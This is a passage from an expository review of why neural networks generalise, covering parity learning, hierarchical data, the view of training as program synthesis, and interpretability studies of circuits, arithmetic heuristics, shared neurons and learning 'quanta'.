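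These results use shallow networks, but a hierarchy can also require depth. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies functions whose terms double in length at each level. With eight inputs, the first level is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈, the second is x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈, and the third is the product of all eight. A network whose depth grows with the logarithm of d can learn such functions efficiently, again one layer at a time. Each layer only tests combinations of terms that earlier layers have found, so the network doesn't have to search all 2ᵈ products. Networks of constant depth can't even approximate these functions as d grows, if they have a realistic number of neurons, limited weights and smooth activations such as tanh or GELU. The result doesn't cover ReLU.

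### A small circuit that gradient descent misses

Parity shows that a function can have a small circuit and still be hard to learn. Training must also be able to reach that circuit in steps that each improve the predictions by a detectable amount.

Gradient descent fails to learn parity functions even when the examples contain enough information to identify them. Each example is a linear equation, modulo 2, about which inputs matter. With 30 inputs, Gaussian elimination usually finds the relevant ones from fewer than 40 examples. Gradient descent can't because it relies on averages over examples, and for parity those averages are nearly zero. With 100 inputs and a parity of four of them, a typical newly initialised network's gradient has a correlation of only about 0.001 with each relevant input.

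*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if every useful component of the gradient is exponentially small, an algorithm that can only estimate averages over the data needs exponentially many estimates or exponential precision. This applies most directly to noisy gradient descent on the whole data distribution, and does not make parity hard for every algorithm.

A small change to the data can give training simpler steps to learn first. Suppose the label is the product of four inputs, each independently +1 three quarters of the time and −1 otherwise. The label then averages +1/8 when any one of these inputs is +1 and −1/8 when it is −1, so each input alone slightly predicts the label. The 2021 staircase paper points out that short parities become staircase functions on such data. The function and its smallest circuit have not changed, so whether training can find the circuit depends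 on the inputs as well as the rule.

### Noisy parity in October 2026

Networks can still learn moderately long parities by brute force. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared small transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain feedforward networks) on parities of half the input bits, where the other half were irrelevant. Both could reliably learn the parity of 8 out of 16 bits from 8,000 training examples. These covered only about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs, so the networks had not simply memorised a table.

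More data helped the MLPs, which reached 22 bits with 80,000 examples. For transformers trained for 10,000 steps, more data helped at first and then hurt. Those that received fresh examples at every step failed above 10 bits. The table shows the transformers' results for 18 bits when trained either for 10,000 steps or for a number of steps proportional to the size of the training set.

| Training examples | Training / test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training / test accuracy, proportional steps |
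|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it didn't fit the training data, although the examples contained more than enough information. It learned the rule when trained ten times longer, so the larger dataset had only slowed learning. Paren suggests that more varied data weaken the signal in each update relative to the noise, but didn't measure this. With 8,000 examples, both columns use 10,000 steps, so the difference between 76% and 71% roughly shows how much the averages vary between sets of runs.

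When some labels were wrong, the transformers were less affected by the noise, while the MLPs often memorised it. The MLPs were better at long parities with little noise. Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and only they used weight decay and dropout.

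In another experiment, each input contained five short parities that matched the label 60% of the time and a longer one that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they usually failed to use the reliable parity when it had 10 or more bits. So when a network has an easier way to reach low training error, it may not learn the rule that generalises.

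### Is natural data hierarchical?

The main objection to all these experiments is that the researchers put the hierarchy into the data. Poggio and others conceded in 2017 that their theory did not explain why practical problems should have this structure, and conjectured that it comes from the wiring of the human cortex. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) quotes this concession and offers a counterexample, the path of an object attracted by many others. The counterexample is not convincing, because a computer can break the calculation into small parts by simulating the path in small time steps and adding up forces that each depend on only two objects. But the objection holds without it, since a function can be compositionally sparse without having any parts that correlate with the label.

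Cagnetta and colleagues used their formula to estimate how many examples a network needs to learn the ten classes of images in CIFAR10. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, they got between about 1,000 and 30,000, similar to what modern networks need. However, they chose numbers of levels and synonyms that seemed reasonable, without measuring them. With five levels and 15 synonyms, the formula would give over seven million.

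*Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (2026) studies grammars with random rules and derives scaling laws consistent with Heaps' law, the observation that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. This agreement is weak evidence that language is hierarchical, because drawing words independently from a realistic frequency distribution also produces Heaps' law.

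Favero tested for hierarchy in data by adding noise to images and text and having trained diffusion models remove it. If the data are hierarchical, a little noise should change only details, while above a certain noise level the high-level content should change abruptly. Data that merely fall into separate clusters could also show an abrupt change, but in hierarchical data, distant parts of the image or text should also change together near this threshold, because a new high-level feature alters everything below it. Favero found the predicted transition in both images and language.

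This supports a hierarchy in the inputs, and the simple-to-complex features found in image networks are consistent with it. It is less clear whether the parts at each level of natural data correlate with the labels strongly enough to guide training, as they do in the Random Hierarchy Model but not in parity. Cagnetta and colleagues propose testing whether language models' internal activity stops changing when one swaps synonyms. A stricter test would be whether this insensitivity to synonyms appears at the training-set size where the correlations first become detectable.

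## Do circuit explanations hold for large networks?

Researchers have found learned circuits in large image and language models, but few experiments connect those circuits with accuracy on new data. The broadest version of the circuit explanation, that training is a search for simple programs, therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

### Training as a search for programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) argues that deep learning succeeds because training finds simple programs that fit the data. Furman uses "program" narrowly, to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. He compares the architecture to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a general grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Training configures the architecture, and the resulting circuit may be much simpler than the grid.

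This comparison is based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. On any sequence, its total loss exceeds that of any computable method by at most a constant, which depends on that method's complexity. But no computer can carry it out exactly, and even the approximations Furman considers take exponential time. Furman suggests that gradient descent finds similar solutions with much less computation.

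The direct evidence is learned circuits, mainly the one for modular addition and those in the image network InceptionV1. Furman accepts that such clean results are rare and could be exceptions, so the post also relies on broader patterns. Networks represent functions of a million pixels with a practical number of weights, which would be impossible if those functions had no structure. They generalise when trained on true labels, which may follow a short program, but not when trained on random ones. Networks with different designs and starting weights often develop similar internal representations, which Furman takes as a sign that they converge on the same few good programs.

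None of these patterns is specific to programs. Compositional sparsity can explain why a network can represent a function, but not why training finds it. Any account of generalisation has to explain the random-label experiment. Two networks trained on photographs might converge because both need edge detectors, even if they use them differently afterwards. If a linear map turns one network's activity into the other's, both contain much the same information, but they may process it in different steps.

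Furman also describes two gaps in the theory, one of which is that nobody has defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights. Suppose one setting of the weights implements a program with an extra subroutine and another implements it without. If we move gradually from one to the other, the network's behaviour also changes gradually, and there is no natural point at which the subroutine disappears. Furman hopes singular learning theory can help, because redundant weights let a large network act like a smaller one.

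The other gap is explaining how training could find good programs in a reasonable time. Furman guesses that programs with shared parts lie close together in the space of weights, which would let training build complex programs out of simpler ones. Furman calls this idea speculative.

### Objections from readers

A commenter on Furman's post, a researcher with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab, objected to the term "program synthesis". It already refers to techniques for generating code from specifications or examples, so the commenter suggested "program induction" instead. Furman kept "synthesis" because training seems to construct a solution bit by bit instead of enumerating candidates. The commenter replied that enumeration is a standard synthesis technique.

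Once Furman had clarified the claim, the commenter found it close to obvious and asked what else networks could be doing besides searching for simple solutions made of parts. If there is no imaginable alternative, the claim doesn't rule much out, which is a more serious problem than the dispute over its name. The commenter had a more specific expectation, that networks would be about as modular as biological systems, with a lot of strange coupling between parts, and would find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest.

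Another commenter thought that Furman's "short programs" were really simple functions. All networks with the same architecture and precision take the same number of bits to write down, so none is a shorter program than another. Accuracy on new inputs also depends only on the function a network computes, so a complete table of sums is as accurate as a trigonometric method that gives the same answers. Furman replied that training acts on the implementation. Two networks that compute the same function have the same loss, but changing their weights can affect them differently, so they may go on to learn different things. Furman therefore places an "effective program" between the weights and the function.

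The commenter is right about why a finished network is accurate, and Furman is right that the implementation matters for how training produced that network. However, the reply relies on the effective program, which nobody has defined. The same commenter pointed out that computers store weights with finite precision, so the contrast between discrete programs and continuous weights may not matter much. But rounding the weights only turns the gradual path between two programs into a long series of small steps, and we still wouldn't know which step removes the subroutine.

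A third commenter raised the problem of search and recalled an experiment in which a network had to compute the XOR of k simple image classifications. Training on only the final answers stopped working at around k = 4, but adding labels for the intermediate classifications made it work up to about k = 20. Furman agreed that gradient descent fails to find some short programs, including pseudorandom functions, which raise the same problem as secure ciphers.

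These concessions narrow the hypothesis to simple programs that training can reach through useful intermediate steps. The narrower hypothesis is still incomplete, because a general preference for short programs would not predict that accuracy depends on the architecture and on whether the training data includes altered copies.

### From photographs to language models

InceptionV1 was an important early case because it classifies real photographs into 1,000 categories. Olah and colleagues found that one of its car detectors has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part. The network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, which later join. The same edge and curve detectors contribute to recognising many objects, as one would expect if the network were built from reusable parts.

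Olah and colleagues studied how a network that already worked recognises things. They did not look for similar circuits in a network trained on random labels, or check whether networks with clearer circuits generalise better. They described the network's behaviour but did not test why it is accurate on new photographs.

Induction heads are better evidence. These are parts of a language model's attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the score of the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". The rule also works for names that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads form during a short stretch of training in which models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, removing these heads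 damaged that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the ability improved.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a language model with sparser components that are easier to interpret, then graphs how these components influence one another on a given prompt. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and contributed to the answer "Austin". Swapping in the features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the model used the state as an intermediate step, at least on this prompt.

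The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, object that such a graph shows which features matter for one input, but not how the features depend on one another over all inputs, or what function connects them. This matters because generalisation concerns inputs that nobody has traced. The 2026 finding that standard scores sometimes favour the worse of two candidate circuits is another reason for caution.

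Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, cite two 2026 studies that follow models through training. One examined saved copies of language models and found that they learned component tasks before the composite tasks that need them. The other found sudden improvements on particular groups of examples, hidden by a smooth average loss. Both studies track how well models perform over time, which brings them closer to the question of generalisation. However, learning component tasks first doesn't show that one part of the network performs the component task and another part reuses its result.

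### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Large language models seem to add numbers by combining many partial rules rather than by using the method taught in school. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that several open models use for simple arithmetic and found no single algorithm. Many neurons each responded to a pattern in the numbers, such as an operand falling in a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fit the pattern. No pattern was enough by itself, but together they accounted for most of the models' accuracy. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

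The circuit-tracing researchers found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described some of the same open models more simply: the model represents numbers as points on a helix and adds them by rotation, much like the small networks trained on modular addition. Both descriptions could be partly right, since neurons that respond to numeric patterns could be responding to positions on a helix.

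Whether a bag of heuristics still counts as a circuit explanation depends largely on whether the heuristics combine by AND or by OR. Suppose one rule subtracts 20 from the score of every answer that doesn't end in 5, and another subtracts 20 from every answer outside the range 91–99. Only 95 avoids both penalties. The model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential, so losing 20 points makes an answer about 500 million times less likely. Adding the two scores therefore works like an AND, and the two crude rules together produce an exact answer.

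A memorised sum, by contrast, adds 20 to the score of 95 when the input is 36 + 59 and otherwise does nothing. A thousand such entries act as an OR of a thousand cases and have no effect on any other sum. In both examples the model adds up scores, so the way the scores combine doesn't distinguish AND from OR. Deleting a rule is more informative. Deleting the last-digit rule should worsen answers to sums of every size, while deleting a memorised sum should affect only that sum.

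The AND reduces the number of table entries needed to add two numbers from 0 to 99. A single table covering every pair would have 10,000 entries. A table for the last digit of the sum has 100. A table for the rough size of the sum has 441 if each number is rounded to the nearest multiple of 5, which leaves 21 possible values per number. Rounding changes the sum by at most 4 in either direction, so the estimate leaves nine consecutive candidates, and no two of them have the same last digit. Together, the two small tables give all 10,000 answers correctly with 541 entries.

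This circuit is small compared with the full table, and someone who had filled in both small tables from a sample of sums would get the remaining sums right. It differs from column addition, the usual method, which can reuse the same 200 entries (two digits and a possible carry) for numbers of any length. The rounding table grows to 40,401 entries for numbers up to 999. Heuristics of this kind could therefore explain accuracy on unseen sums of familiar size, but a network that relies on them should have trouble with longer numbers.

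Finding heuristics is evidence against the idea that models learn one clean algorithm per task, but not against circuit explanations in general. If the heuristics are broad and combine mostly by AND, the explanation still holds in a looser form, but if most of them cover only a few cases, the collection is closer to a lookup table. The arithmetic studies don't settle which is true, because the models' training data is so large that it may have included many of the test sums.

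### How shared neurons hide a formula

Even a network that computes a short formula can be hard to interpret. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained networks with 16 true/false inputs and 16 hidden neurons to compute an OR of eight ANDs, each taking two inputs. Although there were enough neurons to give each AND two of its own, training spread each AND over several neurons, and most neurons helped compute several ANDs.

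In one network, groups of neurons reliably compute the clauses of the formula, though no single neuron does. The clause x₃ AND x₁₁ uses six neurons, one of which also responds to three other pairs. Each of the six adds the two inputs and subtracts a threshold, so it switches on strongly only when both inputs are 1. The researchers call these six neurons the code for the pair. The inputs x₃ and x₄ belong to different ANDs, and their codes overlap in only two neurons. If both are 1, they produce a weaker false signal, which another neuron with a negative output weight cancels.

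Adler and colleagues think training produces shared neurons because there are many more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones. Large networks also have shared neurons. In InceptionV1, the car detector feeds into a layer where several neurons that mainly detect dogs also respond to cars.

In the 16-neuron network, the weight columns for paired inputs are almost identical for neurons with positive output weights. The weights look random until one places these columns side by side, which requires knowing which inputs are paired. The recovery method based on correlations between columns doesn't require this knowledge. It succeeds in networks with a small test error, which links a readable circuit to accuracy on new inputs more directly than most work on large models does.

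The recovered logic doesn't always have the same form as the formula that generated the labels. When the labels came from an AND of ORs, such as (x₃ OR x₁₁) AND (x₉ OR x₁₂), the network learned the equivalent rule that no pair may have both inputs false. It computed an OR of ANDs over the negated inputs and then negated the result. A researcher who looked only for ORs in the first layer would have found none.

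The number of codes that fit into a network is also limited, and the limit can be estimated. In a network with 32 inputs and 32 neurons, about half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of each one's 32 input weights are positive, which gives roughly 16 × 16 = 256 positive input weights. Coding a four-input AND in one neuron takes four of these weights, so there is room for about 64 codings, or two neurons per AND in a formula with 32 ANDs. The trained networks reached an average of about two neurons per AND, and their errors began to rise when the average fell below somewhere between 1.5 and 2.

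Adler and colleagues conclude that these networks have no "Plan B" once the codes no longer fit. That conclusion may not hold for overparameterised networks. The largest network in these experiments had about 2,200 weights and was trained on 20,000 examples, so it had little capacity to memorise them instead. The rising error was also training error, so it measures how much the networks could fit rather than how well they generalised.

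Another experiment barely tests generalisation. Networks had to detect four 1s in a row in a 128-bit string. The codes showed up clearly as runs of four positive weights, and test accuracy was 99%. But every string contained exactly six 1s, all within a stretch of eight bits, and there are only 2,548 such strings. The 10,000 training examples almost certainly included most of them.

Almost all these results are for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, the researchers propose decoding the layers in order, using the features found in each layer to interpret the next. They describe how this would work in principle but have no general method for doing it.

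### What would count against the claim?

Furman responds to the messiness of large networks by arguing that we may be using tools that work at the wrong level. The post cites a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running video games. Disabling individual transistors revealed little about how the games worked, even though the chip was executing programs.

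Failing to find structure doesn't prove there is none. But engineers already knew that the chip ran programs, and we don't yet know whether neural networks do. If we blame every failure on the tools, no failure can count against the hypothesis, and successes are then weaker evidence for it.

A better approach is to say in advance what should reveal the structure. Adler and colleagues did this in a small way by adding a layer that scrambled the inputs before they reached the network, which made the next layer's weights look random. If the network had learned the usual codes, multiplying those weights by the scrambling matrix should recover the codes. The result could easily have been noise, but the codes reappeared.

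Researchers could apply the same approach to larger models by planting a known rule in the training data and deciding before training how to recover it. The claim would be weakened if the method worked in smaller networks but often found no trace of the rule in larger models that applied it correctly to new cases. It would also be weakened if the supposed circuit appeared just as often in models that had only memorised the examples. If deleting the circuit ruined the answers to training examples but not to new ones, the circuit would not be what made the model generalise.

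Description length is a more general measure. It adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. The 16-input network has 288 weights, which take 2,304 bits at 8 bits each. There are about two million ways to divide 16 inputs into pairs, so the formula takes only 21 bits if we already know its general form. If the formula and the network disagree on 1% of 10,000 inputs, listing the disagreements takes about 800 bits, and the explanation is still much shorter than the weights. If they disagree on 5%, the corrections take about 2,900 bits, and listing the weights takes fewer bits.

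Braun and colleagues (2025) built on this idea with a method that splits a network's weights into individually simple components, using as few as possible for each input. The circuit explanation predicts that networks trained on true labels should have shorter descriptions of this kind than networks trained to the same accuracy on random labels. A long description is weak evidence by itself, because the search may have missed a shorter one, so a test should use the same search on both networks. The short training codes that Qiu and colleagues found in 2026 can't replace this test, because they don't divide the model into working parts.

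### Splitting training into discrete units

Minniti and colleagues make a different part of the claim measurable, namely the order in which a network learns its parts. They describe training as the acquisition of "quanta", reusable computations that a network either has or lacks and that each input either needs or doesn't. The priority of a quantum is

demand / conditional complexity,

where demand is the share of examples that need it, and conditional complexity is how hard it is to learn given what the network already has. The quantum with the highest priority comes next.

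Suppose one computation is needed for 10% of examples and has a complexity of 1, while another is needed for 50% and has a complexity of 10. Their priorities are 0.1 and 0.05, so the network learns the rarer one first. If learning it reduces the other's complexity to 2, the other's priority rises to 0.25. Similarly, learning to square a number and then squaring three times may be easier for a network than learning x⁸ directly.

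Minniti and colleagues tested this on short parities. In one experiment, a network learned 64 parities of two bits each, some much more common in the data than others. The loss on each parity dropped suddenly, but at different times, so the average loss declined smoothly. The fall in the average was 22.6 times as wide as the typical fall for a single parity. The loss generally dropped earlier for more common parities (the rank correlation between frequency and the time of the drop was −0.80).

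A second experiment used pairs of parities joined by NAND, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. The theory predicts that the loss falls in steps. If the network has learned only one of the two parities, half the time that parity is 0 and the answer must be 1. The other half of the time, the answer depends entirely on the parity it hasn't learned, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The average is half a bit. In the example Minniti and colleagues highlight, the held-out loss levelled off at almost exactly this value, then dropped sharply when the network learned the missing parity.

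The order of learning also depended on the data. When questions about the composite function were only 1.1 times as common as questions about its simpler component, the network learned the component first. When they were five times as common, it usually learned the composite function first, apparently by a more direct route, even though the target functions were the same. Researchers therefore can't use the structure of the task alone to infer which parts a network has learned. This is a problem for any version of the hypothesis that predicts networks will recover the program behind the data.

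The theory can also produce a power law like those that describe how language models improve with size. If the demand for the k-th quantum is proportional to k^(−1−α), the loss remaining after learning K quanta is proportional to K^(−α). With α = 0.5, learning four times as many quanta would halve the remaining loss. However, the power law follows from an assumption about how demand falls as computations become more specialised, and nobody has measured that decline in a language model. Other theories also predict power laws, so observing one doesn't support the quanta theory over the others.

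Minniti and colleagues then trained a transformer to turn numerals into English number names, and used saved copies from its training to identify candidate quanta. A model assembled from these quanta reproduced much of the transformer's behaviour. They also used the structure of the quanta as additional training targets, which improved generalisation. This is encouraging because the quanta were used to change accuracy, not just to describe it. But the extra targets give the network information about intermediate steps, which would probably help even if ordinary training never produced such quanta.

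The main risk is circular reasoning. If researchers identify a quantum by a sudden drop in loss, they can't then use that drop as evidence that quanta exist. A single drop could also come from several partial computations that became useful together, as Minniti and colleagues acknowledge. In the parity experiments, they avoided the problem because they knew the components beforehand. To do the same for a language model, researchers would have to name a unit early in training and list the examples that depend on it, then check whether the loss on new examples of that kind falls at the same time.
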